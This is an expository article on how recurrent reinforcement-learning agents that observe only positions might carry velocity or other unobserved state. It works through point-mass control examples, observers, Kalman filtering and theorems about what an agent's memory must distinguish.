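# How recurrent reinforcement-learning agents encode velocity and other unobserved state, and how to test for it

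## What does an agent that sees only positions lack, and what can its memory hold?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. At each moment the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In many physical tasks the observation contains positions or angles but no velocities. Suppose an agent is trying to balance a pendulum upright with a motor at the pivot, and it sees a single snapshot of the pendulum leaning 20 degrees to the right. If the pendulum is swinging left, it is rising towards the top and may need braking so that it does not overshoot. If it is swinging right, it is falling, and the motor has to push it back to the left. The correct torque therefore depends on the pendulum's velocity, which the agent cannot determine from the snapshot.

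A single observation of positions doesn't include velocity, so the agent can get it only from earlier observations. Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to swing a pendulum upright from its angle alone, and wrote that velocity "must be estimated from the history". This statement combines two claims, and the first can be true without the second. The first, which nobody disputes, is that information about motion has to come from earlier observations. The second is that the agent turns this information into an estimate of velocity, which is a claim about what happens inside a trained network.

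Velocity is an example of unobserved state, meaning a variable of the environment that affects what happens next but is missing from the current observation. Heess and colleagues also used a task in which a cart balances a pole, where the pole's length changed between episodes and was never included in the observations. The agent could learn the length only from how the pole responded. The length stays fixed within an episode, but velocity changes at every step, so the agent has to keep updating its memory of velocity.

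### The decision problem and its terms

The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as sets of states, actions and observations, together with rules for how actions change the state, what reward follows and how likely each observation is in each state. For the pendulum, the state is the angle and the angular velocity, the action is a torque, the observation is the angle, and the reward is highest when the pendulum stands upright. The history is the list of all observations and actions so far in the episode.

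A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. A position-only policy receives observations that contain positions or angles but no velocities, and it may or may not have a memory. At a given angle, a memoryless position-only policy must apply the same torque, or draw from the same probability distribution over torques, whether the swing is leftward or rightward.

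*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives a small example of how much reward an agent can lose by acting only on its current observation. Two states look alike. In each, one of two actions earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, where the opposite action is the right one. The wrong action loses R. A fixed rule from observation to action earns R at most once and loses R at every later step. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible total is 10, while the fixed rule gets −8 at best. A larger R widens the gap without limit. Choosing by coin toss raises the expected total to 0. Alternating the two actions loses R on the first step at most, but it requires memory. Singh and colleagues designed the example to make the loss large. It shows that the loss has no general bound, but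 how much a pendulum controller loses has to be found by experiment.

An agent that keeps track of the past could, in principle, maintain a belief, the probability distribution over the true state given the history. After a single exact reading of the pendulum's angle, the belief is certain about the angle and spread out over velocities, and later readings narrow it. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four squares, where one is the goal and the other three look the same. The agent starts with equal probability on those three and tries twice to move east, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If it has not reached the goal after either attempt, the belief puts probability 0.736 on the easternmost square.

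The belief is a sufficient statistic for control, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would improve its prediction of the state or raise its expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. The best single guess at the state is not enough in general, because an uncertain agent may benefit from acting to gather information. The split between estimator and policy is probably why people tend to read a network's memory as an estimate. Although the belief is sufficient, an agent may manage with less information or with something else.

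### How a recurrent policy carries the past

A recurrent policy replaces the growing history with a vector of fixed size, the hidden state $h_t$. At step $t$ the network reads the observation $o_t$, combines it with the hidden state left over from the step before, and so obtains

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Another layer, the readout, turns $h_t$ into an action, and the network keeps $h_t$ for the next step. The carried state is $h_{t-1}$, the vector the network holds before it reads the current observation. Only the carried state is strictly memory, because $h_t$ also contains information from the current observation.

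Many designs also feed the previous action $a_{t-1}$ into the hidden-state update. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) do this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* and point out that the update then has the same inputs as the belief update, which computes a new belief from the old one, the last action and the new observation. The last action matters for velocity because it changed the speed. A deterministic policy could do without this input, since its last action was a function of its hidden state. During training, however, agents usually add random noise to their actions to explore, and the hidden state alone then no longer determines the action taken.

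The common kinds of memory differ in the function $f$. A plain recurrent network multiplies the old state and the new observation by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum, so all of its memory is squashed at every step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$ in a similar way and then blends it with the old state, entry by entry: $h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde h_t$. The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the observation and the old state, so the network can keep one entry almost unchanged while it overwrites another. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) also uses gates and keeps a separate cell state for storage. A linear state-space model updates its state without squashing, using $h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t$ with $\Lambda$ diagonal. Each entry of memory is therefore a weighted sum of past observations, with weights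 that fade, and sometimes oscillate, with age. Nonlinear processing comes afterwards. A window, or frame stack, has no hidden state, and the policy receives the last $m$ observations side by side.

These differences can affect whether training succeeds. Heess and colleagues found that an LSTM agent reliably learned the cart task with an unknown pole length and no velocity readings, while a plain recurrent network did considerably worse. They suspect the plain network struggled because the training signal failed to travel back through episodes of 350 steps.

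Windows have a different trouble. In Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, the difficulty of learning an arbitrary function of a window grows exponentially with its length: with ten possible readings there are 100 windows of length two and 100,000 of length five. Their alternative is a memory trace, a running average that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation,

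$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, o_t,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. It is about the simplest linear memory there is. A window drops an observation completely once it is $m$ steps old, whereas in the trace the observation fades by a factor $\lambda$ per step and never quite disappears.

### What reward asks of the memory

Training usually makes no explicit use of velocity. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each action would have changed the total reward. Backpropagation through time carries that signal from each action back through $h_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and earlier hidden states to adjust the weights. Training tends to preserve a hidden state that separates leftward from rightward swings because it leads to better torques, but the reward does not depend on whether that state encodes the difference in units of velocity.

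*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by ranking requirements for a summary of the history. The weakest is that two histories can share a summary only if every action has the same optimal value after both, where value means the total reward expected from then on. A stronger requirement is that the summary also predicts the next reward and the next summary. The strongest, which corresponds to the belief, is that it predicts the next observation. The paper places recurrent agents trained on reward alone in the weakest class. Under the weakest requirement, two pendulum histories that end at the same angle with slightly different speeds may share a summary if every torque has the same optimal value after both. A summary that predicts the next angle must distinguish them. The ranking gives the minimum that an optimal agent must keep,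 and a trained network may keep more.

Some evidence suggests that training discards irrelevant information from the agent's memory. Lambrechts and colleagues added irrelevant, randomly drifting variables to a maze task and a mountain-walking task, then measured how much information the hidden state held about each part of the belief. Over training, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell, though neither task involves a hidden velocity.

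Yet memory can be useful even when the recurrent weights are untrained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave the recurrent units random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. They tested simulated bodies in seven settings, some with velocities removed from the observation and some with positions removed. The frozen linear unit reached an average return of 791.8, or 95 per cent of its trained counterpart's 831.9, and the frozen GRU reached 92 per cent of its trained counterpart's return. A random recurrent network evidently retains enough of the recent past for later layers to use. The comparison on these bodies includes no memoryless agent, so it doesn't show how much of the return depended on memory. Even so, the results make it doubtful that finding velocity in the hidden state shows that training put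 it there.

### A point mass on a line

A pendulum has gravity and a curved path, which make exact sums awkward. A simpler system has the same gap in its observations. A mass of 1 kg slides without friction along a line. Its position $p$, in metres, is what the agent observes; its velocity $v$, in metres per second, is hidden. Every 0.1 s the agent chooses a force $u$, in newtons, which stays constant until the next choice. Newton's law then gives, exactly,

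$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,v_t + 0.005\,u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,u_t.$$

The sensor has no noise, and the aim is to bring the mass to rest at $p = 0$.

Suppose the mass is at $p = 1$. If it is moving towards the target at 1 m/s, a steady force of +0.5 N, directed away from the target, brings it to rest exactly at the origin after two seconds. If it is moving away at 1 m/s, the same force pushes it further away, and the agent needs a negative force instead. The two situations form an alias pair because they have the same current observation but different histories, and they call for different actions. Past positions and forces distinguish them, and the system is simple enough that one can write down every quantity a memory might use to do so.

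### Present, represented as velocity, and used

Saying that an agent "encodes velocity" can mean three things. The weakest is that velocity could be worked out from the agent's hidden state. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from the hidden state. A successful probe doesn't show that training put the information there, as Wang and colleagues' frozen networks demonstrate.

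A stronger claim is that the memory represents this information as velocity, so that some part of the hidden state rises and falls with $v$ whatever the position. Other formats would work as well. The agent could store the previous position and subtract it from the current one when it needs the velocity. *PVEs* (Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues, 2017) builds this by hand into an image-processing network, which extracts a position from each image and computes velocity as a scaled difference between the last two. The network therefore carries a position from one step to the next. The agent could also keep a memory trace. For a point mass that has been moving steadily, a trace with $\lambda = 0.5$ lags behind the true position by $0.1v$. It reads 0.9 when the mass is at 1.0 moving at 1 m/s, and also when the mass is at 1.1 moving at 2 m/s, so the agent needs both the trace and the current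 position to determine the velocity.

The memory might also hold a quantity more directly tied to the choice of action. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that an agent's hidden state can act as the co-state instead of representing the full belief. The co-state is the gradient of the optimal cost with respect to the state, so it measures how a small change in state would change future cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs, it is a fixed matrix times the state estimate. In the point mass, each of its entries is therefore a weighted sum of position and velocity, and the best force is proportional to one of those sums. An agent could store only that sum, with no separate entry for velocity.

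The remaining claim is that the agent acts on the information. A hidden state of 64 numbers may contain a perfect copy of $v$ that the readout gives no weight, in which case altering that copy would not change any action. Showing that the agent uses the information requires deliberately changing the input or the hidden state and checking whether the force changes with it. Even then, the result does not show the format in which the agent stores the information. A point-mass agent that stores the last position and the last force can produce the same forces at every step as one that stores a velocity estimate, so their ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them.

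## Must a policy that sees only positions estimate velocity to act well?

An agent controlling the point mass need not estimate velocity, but it does need something besides the current position. Without friction, no fixed rule that sets the force from the current position alone can bring the mass to rest from every starting state. Remembering one number is enough, and that number can be an earlier position.

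Engineers have worked on this problem for decades because most robots measure joint angles but not joint speeds. *A Survey on Output Feedback Control of Robot Manipulators* (2018) attributes this to the cost, volume and weight of speed sensors. Yet most controllers for robot arms apply a force with two parts, one proportional to the position error and one proportional to its rate of change. Control theory therefore has several ways to replace the missing speed signal, and some of them work without estimating velocity accurately.

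### Why the current position is not enough

Suppose first that the agent can change the force continuously and uses a memoryless rule $u = -g(p)$. Let $G$ be a function whose slope is $g$, and define the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + G(p).$$

The energy's rate of change is $v\,u + g(p)\,v$, which is zero because $u = -g(p)$. With $g(p) = p$, the mass moves as if on a spring. Released from rest at $p = 1$, it oscillates forever between $p = 1$ and $p = -1$, passing the origin at 1 m/s. Another choice of $g$ changes the motion but still removes no energy, so a mass that starts with more energy than it would have at rest at the origin can never settle there.

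Yadav (2016), in *Output feedback control, Observability and Observer design*, works through the linear case for the same frictionless mass. The rule $u = -Kp$ with $K = 1$ makes the mass oscillate without decay. A larger $K$ only makes the oscillation faster, and a negative $K$ pushes the mass away from the target. Litsyn, Nepomnyaschchikh and Ponosov (2000), in *Hybrid dynamical systems vs. ordinary differential equations*, consider a mass attached to a spring and note that no ordinary function of position, even a nonlinear one, makes it settle. According to *Stabilization of planar systems by hybrid controls* (2004), discontinuous rules also fail.

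The agent in the running example chooses a force only every 0.1 s, which makes matters slightly worse. With $u_t = -p_t$ the equations of motion become

$$p_{t+1} = 0.995\,p_t + 0.1\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.1\,p_t.$$

The behaviour of such a linear system depends on its characteristic roots, the factors by which its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step. If every root has size below 1, the motion dies away. Here the two roots are complex numbers of equal size whose product is 1.005, so each has size $\sqrt{1.005} \approx 1.0025$. The oscillation grows by about 0.25 per cent a step, or 17 per cent over each 6.3 s swing, and doubles in about 28 s.

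The growth comes from holding the force constant between readings. On average the force reflects the position half a step earlier, so it pulls back a little too weakly as the mass moves away from the origin and a little too strongly as the mass returns. This is equivalent to negative friction of 0.05 N per m/s. Changing the gain does not stop the growth, because with $u_t = -k p_t$ the product of the roots is $1 + 0.005k$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $k$.

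### One remembered position

Now let the agent remember the previous position and apply

$$u_t = -15\,p_t + 14\,p_{t-1}.$$

Rearranging the terms shows what this does:

$$u_t = -p_t - 1.4\,\frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{0.1}.$$

The position gain is 1 and the velocity gain is 1.4. These are close to the best possible gains for a common measure of cost, $p^2 + u^2$ added up over time, for which the optimal continuous force is $-p - \sqrt{2}\,v$. The characteristic equation is

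$$x^3 - 1.925\,x^2 + 1.005\,x - 0.07 = 0,$$

and its largest roots have size 0.924. The motion shrinks by nearly 8 per cent a step and halves in about 0.9 s.

The policy also handles the alias pair at $p = 1$. If the mass has been coasting towards the target at 1 m/s, the previous position was 1.1 and the force is $-15 + 15.4 = +0.4$ N, which gently brakes the mass. If it has been coasting away at 1 m/s, the previous position was 0.9 and the force is $-15 + 12.6 = -2.4$ N.

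The memory in this policy holds a position. A stored value of 1.1 is compatible with any velocity at all, and only its difference from the current reading carries information about motion. Even the difference is not quite the current velocity. It is the average velocity over the last step, and the force has been changing the velocity in the meantime. The exact formula is

$$v_t = \frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{0.1} + 0.05\,u_{t-1}.$$

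An agent therefore also has to remember its last action to compute the true velocity. After a force of −2.4 N, the velocity estimated from positions alone is off by 0.12 m/s. The position-difference encoder of Jonschkowski and colleagues also doesn't correct for the last action.

For the point mass, leaving it out does no harm. If the agent applies $-p_t - 1.4\,v_t$ with the exact velocity, the largest roots have size 0.930, so the motion dies away slightly more slowly than with the inexact difference. The velocity gain doesn't have to be precise either. With the position gain at 1, this kind of policy is stable for any velocity gain between about 0.05 and 19.9. Below the lower limit, the gain is too small to cancel the negative friction of the held force.

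Using a past position is not enough by itself. The rule $u_t = -p_{t-1}$ uses only an old position, and the oscillation then grows by 0.74 per cent a step, three times as fast as before, because the force lags further behind the mass. An old position can be enough when the system oscillates on its own. *Delayed Feedback Control near Hopf Bifurcation* (2008) analyses the van der Pol oscillator, whose small oscillations grow without any outside force. Feedback from the position one time unit earlier can stop them, though feedback from the current position cannot. In a regular oscillation $p = \cos t$, the position a time $\tau$ ago equals $p\cos\tau - v\sin\tau$, so it carries some information about the current velocity. A free point mass does not oscillate on its own, so controlling it requires both the current position and an old one.

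The memory need not even hold a position. *Stabilization of planar systems by hybrid controls* credits Zvi Artstein with a hybrid controller that brings the oscillator to rest by switching between discrete modes. Similarly, an agent can stop the point mass by applying $u = -150p$ on odd steps and $u = +100p$ on even steps. Over each pair of steps the motion shrinks by a factor of 0.935 on average, so the mass eventually comes to rest, although the forces are enormous. This agent remembers only whether the step is odd or even. The method works because velocity affects the next position, and the alternating gains turn that effect into damping.

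The agent must act on something besides the current position, and if its gains are constant, its force must depend on how the mass is moving. However, it does not need to store a variable equal to the velocity.

### An observer that stores neither position nor velocity

An agent may still benefit from computing velocity. A standard tool for this in control theory is an observer, a dynamical system that runs alongside the real one and estimates its unobserved state from measurements and past actions. *Linear optimal control systems* (Kwakernaak and Sivan, 1972) traces the idea to David Luenberger's work in the 1960s. Because the point mass's position is already observed, it needs only a reduced-order observer, which here estimates just the velocity.

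Suppose the agent has an estimate $\hat v_t$. With it, the agent can predict the next position as $p_t + 0.1\hat v_t + 0.005u_t$. If the mass turns out to be further along than predicted, the estimate was too low, and the agent corrects it in proportion to the discrepancy:

$$\hat v_{t+1} = \hat v_t + 0.1\,u_t + L\,(p_{t+1} - p_t - 0.1\,\hat v_t - 0.005\,u_t).$$

Subtracting this from the true velocity shows that each step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.1L$. With $L = 2$, the error shrinks by a fifth each step, whatever its initial size.

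As written, the agent would have to store both the velocity estimate and the last position. It can combine them into one number, $z_t = \hat v_t - L p_t$, which follows the rule

$$z_{t+1} = (1 - 0.1L)\,z_t - 0.1L^2\,p_t + (0.1 - 0.005L)\,u_t.$$

When the next reading arrives, the agent computes $\hat v = z + Lp$. For $L = 2$, the update rule is $z_{t+1} = 0.8z_t - 0.4p_t + 0.09u_t$. Yadav derives the continuous-time version, $\dot z = -2z - 4p + u$.

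The stored number $z$ depends on position as well as velocity. For a mass at $p = 1$ moving at −1 m/s, an accurate observer with $L = 2$ stores −3, the same number it stores for a mass at rest at $p = 1.5$. A faster observer gives position even more weight. In their chapter *Optimal Linear Reconstruction of the State*, Kwakernaak and Sivan design one for a motor shaft, with a gain of about 66. At an angle of 0.1 rad and a speed of 0.5 rad/s, it stores about −6.1 once converged, and nearly all of that comes from the angle.

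Setting $L = 10$ for the point mass makes the estimation error zero after one step. The stored number is then $-10p_{t-1} + 0.05u_{t-1}$, and adding $10p_t$ gives the difference formula from the previous section. Remembering the last position and force is therefore a special case of running an observer.

### Stable control from a wrong velocity

Dropping the force from the observer's continuous equation leaves $\dot z = -\sigma z - \sigma^2 p$, where $\sigma$ takes the place of $L$. Engineers call the output, $z + \sigma p$, a dirty derivative. It is the velocity passed through a smoothing filter, and computing it doesn't require knowing the mass or the forces acting on it. Under a steady force of 1 N, the output stays $1/\sigma$ m/s behind the true velocity.

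Marchi, Fraile and Tabuada (2022), in *Dirty derivatives for output feedback stabilization*, call these signals "approximations, not estimates". They still prove that a controller using them stabilizes a broad class of linear systems if $\sigma$ is large enough. For the continuous point mass with gains of 1 and 1.4, any positive $\sigma$ is large enough. At $\sigma = 1$, the signal can be wrong by 1 m/s under a force of only 1 N, but the mass still comes to rest. Its oscillation decays more slowly, at a rate of 0.27 per second instead of 0.7 with true velocity.

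Loría (2013) proved in *Observer-less Output Feedback Global Tracking Control of Lossless Lagrangian Systems* that a linear filter of this kind, fed only positions, lets frictionless mechanical systems, including robot arms, follow a moving target from any initial state. This much stronger result settled a question that had been open for about 25 years. The gains must be large enough to overcome the forces that arise when moving joints affect each other. A point mass on a line has no such forces, so any positive gains work there.

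These proofs establish stability, but a reinforcement-learning agent is also judged on how quickly it collects reward. A poor velocity signal can slow it down, as the slow decay at $\sigma = 1$ illustrates. Still, reliably bringing the mass to rest does not show that an agent estimates the velocity accurately.

### Measurement noise and the length of memory

Suppose the position readings are no longer exact, and each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The difference between two readings then has an error of $0.01\sqrt{2}$ m, and dividing by the 0.1 s between them gives a velocity error of 0.14 m/s. The one-position policy multiplies the readings by 15 and 14, so noise alone changes each force by about 0.2 N.

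Reading the sensor more often makes a velocity estimate from two successive position readings less accurate. At intervals of 0.01 s, the velocity error would be 1.4 m/s. *Using artificial delays for prescribed/fixed-time static output feedback control of linear systems* (Zhang and Fridman, 2026) reports the same effect in controllers that replace derivatives with differences between delayed readings. In these controllers, a very short delay can amplify disturbances and noise.

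A longer memory helps. If the velocity is constant, the agent can fit a straight line through its last $n$ positions and use the slope, whose error is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.1}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

With ten readings, the error in the velocity estimate is 0.011 m/s, about a thirteenth of the two-point error. Most of the improvement comes from the longer time span. Two readings 0.9 s apart are enough to reduce the error to 0.016 m/s.

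However, a line fitted to past positions gives the velocity at the middle of the window, which is out of date if the mass is accelerating. The next table shows both errors, with the second calculated for a steady force of 1 N that the agent ignores.

| Readings in the window | Velocity error from noise (m/s) | Error from ignoring a steady 1 N force (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
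| 5 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.95 |

An agent that remembers its own forces can subtract their effect and remove the second error. It cannot do this for a gust of wind or any other force it doesn't know about. Zhang and Fridman's controller avoids the need to remember forces by working in cycles of three equal intervals. It applies no force during two of them, and during the third it acts on readings taken while the system was coasting. With no noise or disturbance, the system comes to rest at the end of the first cycle.

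An observer can use a long stretch of the past while storing few numbers. The observer with $L = 2$ stores one number, $z$, yet noise gives it a velocity error of only 0.021 m/s, because every old reading still has a small influence on $z$. But it takes about ten steps to reduce an initial error by 90 per cent, whereas the observer with $L = 10$ takes one.

### The Kalman filter and the separation of estimation from control

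For linear systems, the Kalman filter is an observer whose correction gains minimise the mean squared error of the estimate, given the size of the measurement noise and of the unknown disturbances. These gains determine how quickly old readings fade from the estimate. Heavier noise leads to smaller corrections and a longer memory, while stronger disturbances lead to larger corrections and a shorter memory because they make old readings obsolete sooner.

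Suppose a random force with a standard deviation of 0.1 N also acts on the point mass, with a new independent value at each step. The filter keeps an estimate of position and an estimate of velocity. At each step it moves both forward using the equations of motion and its own known force, then compares the predicted position with the reading $y_t$. Writing $\bar p_t$ and $\bar v_t$ for the predictions, it makes the corrections

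$$\hat p_t = \bar p_t + 0.36\,(y_t - \bar p_t), \qquad \hat v_t = \bar v_t + 0.8\,(y_t - \bar p_t).$$

The filter settles on these gains after a while. A reading 1 cm further along than expected then raises the velocity estimate by 0.008 m/s, whereas a two-point difference would raise it by 0.1 m/s. The remaining error is 0.006 m in position and 0.020 m/s in velocity, compared with a velocity error of 0.026 m/s for the one-number observer with $L = 2$ under the same conditions. A reading's influence on the filter's estimates is multiplied by about 0.8 at each step, so readings more than ten or fifteen steps old have little effect.

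Kwakernaak and Sivan calculate a similar case for the motor shaft. With angle noise of 0.01 rad and a random disturbing torque, the optimal filter estimates the angle to about 0.002 rad and the speed to about 0.06 rad/s. As the angle noise goes to zero, the filter becomes a pure differentiator, so with a perfect sensor an optimal velocity estimator needs to remember only the last position.

The filter is also the basis of the best-known argument that a controller should estimate the state. In *Optimal Linear Output Feedback Control Systems*, another chapter of the same book, Kwakernaak and Sivan prove the separation principle, which has two parts. The first is that if a controller designed for a fully observed system receives an observer's estimate instead of the true state, the combined system has the roots of the original controller and those of the observer. In the point mass, using $-p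 - 1.4\hat v$ with the $L = 2$ observer gives roots of size 0.930 from the controller and 0.8 from the observer. The designer can therefore choose the two sets of roots separately and still know that the whole system is stable. Dirty derivatives don't have this property, because they need not converge to the true velocity, so Marchi and colleagues had to prove stability for the whole loop at once.

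For a linear system with white noise (noise that is independent from moment to moment) and a quadratic cost, the best linear controller feeds the Kalman filter's estimate into the same gains that would be best if the state were visible. If the noise and the initial state are also Gaussian, no nonlinear controller does better. The agent then needs only the best single guess from its belief, because the agent's actions don't affect the belief's spread.

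The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance in practice. Kwakernaak and Sivan apply it to a cart that balances a pendulum, using measurements of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle. The observer's initial estimate of the state is wrong, and although it is corrected quickly, even this short delay makes the cart move much more violently than it would if the controller had the full state. They judge that a real pendulum would very likely fall over.

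The controller can store its estimate in more than one way. A network could keep the sum and the difference of $\hat p$ and $\hat v$ instead of the two values, adjust its other weights to match, and produce identical forces. If two linear controllers always produce the same forces and neither stores a redundant number, each one's memory is an invertible linear mixture of the other's. A linear network that matches the optimal controller with the fewest possible stored numbers must therefore contain the filter's velocity estimate as a linear mixture of those numbers, although no single one needs to equal it. Larger or nonlinear networks have more freedom, and their memory may also resemble a quantity such as the co-state.

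### When no estimate is needed

Some tasks with a hidden velocity don't require any memory of motion, most often because of friction. If the mass loses energy by itself, a spring-like force $u = -kp$ is enough to bring it to rest. For the point mass with $k = 1$, friction only has to exceed about 0.05 N per m/s to offset the lag of the held force. *Stabilization of physical systems via saturated controllers with only partial state measurements* (2021) uses the natural damping of mechanical systems to shape how they settle, without measuring velocity.

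The amount of friction limits how fast a memoryless linear controller can work. With a friction coefficient $b$ and continuous control, the slowest part of the motion decays at a rate of at most $b/2$, whatever the position gain. The motor shaft in Kwakernaak and Sivan's examples has $b = 4.6$ per second, so position feedback alone reaches at most 2.3 per second, while their controller with an observer reaches 10. Whether friction removes the need to estimate velocity therefore depends on how quickly the agent has to act.

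In other tasks the best action does not depend on velocity. If the agent could set the velocity of the point mass directly, the old velocity would have no influence on the future, and setting it to $-10p$ would take the mass to the origin in one step. A narrow set of starting conditions can also remove the need to estimate velocity. Suppose the mass always starts at rest at $p = 1$. The agent can push with −1 N while $p$ is above 0.5, with +1 N from there down to the origin, and with no force at the origin. The mass arrives after two seconds with zero velocity. On this one path the position determines the velocity, so the agent needs no memory. With a slightly different start, or a gust of wind on the way, the mass would not come to rest at the origin. An evaluation that always uses the same start could easily make this policy look like a general solution.

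A position-only policy may also succeed because the standard of success is loose. The policy $u_t = -p_t$ is unstable, but when started from rest at $p = 1$ it swings out to only about 1.60 m over 200 steps, so it passes if the task is to stay within 2 m for 20 seconds.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures such a gap more carefully, in a linear system where an unobserved variable affects the observed one. The agent is penalised for the squares of the observed variable and of its own action. The hidden variable is not a velocity, and the action changes the observed variable directly, so a memoryless policy can stabilise it. The best such policy incurs a penalty of 0.2196, which is 10.4 per cent higher than the 0.1989 incurred by the optimal controller with a Kalman filter.

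A standard learning algorithm does not find the best memoryless policy. Gözel calculates that its average update settles at a gain fifteen times too large, where the cost is 35 per cent higher than under that policy. The part of the algorithm that predicts future cost attributes unexplained variation to the observed variable, which pushes the policy towards ever stronger reactions. So when a trained agent without memory does badly, the missing information may be only part of the reason.

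## What do general theorems say an agent's memory must distinguish?

A controller for the point mass can work with a velocity estimate, an old position or a number that mixes position and velocity. These examples come from one small system, but a general theorem could prove that any agent that performs well enough must keep certain information, whatever its design or training.

In the classical theory, Kaelbling and colleagues' account implies that an agent can act optimally by acting on its belief, but leaves open whether an agent without one could do equally well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out this gap between sufficient and necessary conditions and proves several theorems about what is necessary.

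### Good regulators and internal models

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), who argue in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a regulator must have the same structure as the system it regulates if it performs as well as possible and is no more complex than necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so it does not establish the title's claim about every good regulator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions complaints that the 1970 paper defines "model" and "goodness" too loosely.

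The usual objection is that trivial regulators can succeed. If the point mass is already at rest at the origin and nothing disturbs it, an agent that always applies zero force regulates it perfectly. Calling this agent a model of the mass would make the word "model" meaningless.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and build it into a new theorem. They count an agent as a good regulator if the system stays within the desired limits forever from at least one set of starting conditions. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as readings arrive. The zero-force agent's belief could be that the mass is at rest, and this belief never changes. The theorem doesn't imply that a good regulator's memory contains anything.

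The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved in 1976 for linear control systems, is narrower and more informative. Roughly, to cancel a persistent outside influence completely, even if the system's parameters change slightly, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the influence. Suppose a steady wind pushes the point mass with 0.1 N. The earlier policy $u_t = -15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$ brings the mass to rest 0.1 m downwind of the target, the only position where its force balances the wind. To hold the mass exactly at the origin, a controller must keep pushing with 0.1 N while its position reading is zero. It therefore needs a memory that can hold a constant value, which it can compute by summing past position errors.

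The model here is of the wind, so the principle doesn't show whether the agent estimates velocity. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* also gives sufficient conditions for constructing a regulator that contains an internal model.

### Predictions as bets

Nayebi asks what an agent must know to bet well. A test is a fixed sequence of future actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow. For the point mass, the actions could be a single step of zero force, and the event could be that the next position is below 1 m. The agent sees the history and bets on whether the event will occur. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent wins if it bet correctly.

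Let $\theta$ be the probability of the event given the history, and let $m = |\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ be its distance from a coin toss. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by $2mw$. Regret $\delta$ is this shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance:

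$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet wrongly, and the limit is tighter when the event is easier to predict. If the event has probability 0.9, a regret of 0.05 means the agent bets wrongly about 6 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.55, the same regret means it bets wrongly about 27 per cent of the time. The argument also works with averages, so the agent may do badly on some bets and may choose its bets at random.

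The theorem about memory follows from this equation. Take two histories that end in the same observation, and a test for which the right bets are opposite. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, the agent must bet in the same way after both. Whatever it does, its two probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1. Now draw pairs of histories and tests at random. Let $q$ be the probability of drawing a case in which the memory merges the two histories although the right bets are opposite, with each event's probability at least $\gamma$ away from one half. The average regret is then at least

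$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The alias pair at $p = 1$ is such a case. After a step of zero force, a mass moving towards the target at 1 m/s will be at 0.9 m, and one moving away at the same speed will be at 1.1 m. An agent whose memory merges the two histories wins the bet on "below 1 m" only half the time on average, when it could win every time. If a tenth of all draws are like this one, the agent's average regret is at least 0.05. An agent with lower regret must therefore distinguish the two histories.

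This bet only separates leftward from rightward motion. A bet on whether the next position exceeds 1.05 m would separate velocities above 0.5 m/s from those below. Forcing the memory to distinguish velocities finely requires many bets with different cut-offs.

Even a full set of bets would not determine the format of an agent's memory. Nayebi shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and neither keeps unnecessary distinctions, their memories are relabellings of each other. Given the current position and the last force, a relabelling can turn a velocity into a previous position, so an agent that remembers either one can win the same bets.

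### Bets that reveal probabilities

Nayebi proves that an outsider cannot always work out an agent's predictions from its even-odds bets. In a small example, a hidden coin weighted towards heads determines at the start whether all later observations will be 0 (heads) or 1 (tails). For any event, the right bet is "yes" if a run of zeros would make the event occur and "no" if it would not. This rule is the same whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Two perfect agents, one for each coin, therefore make identical bets although their correct predictions differ.

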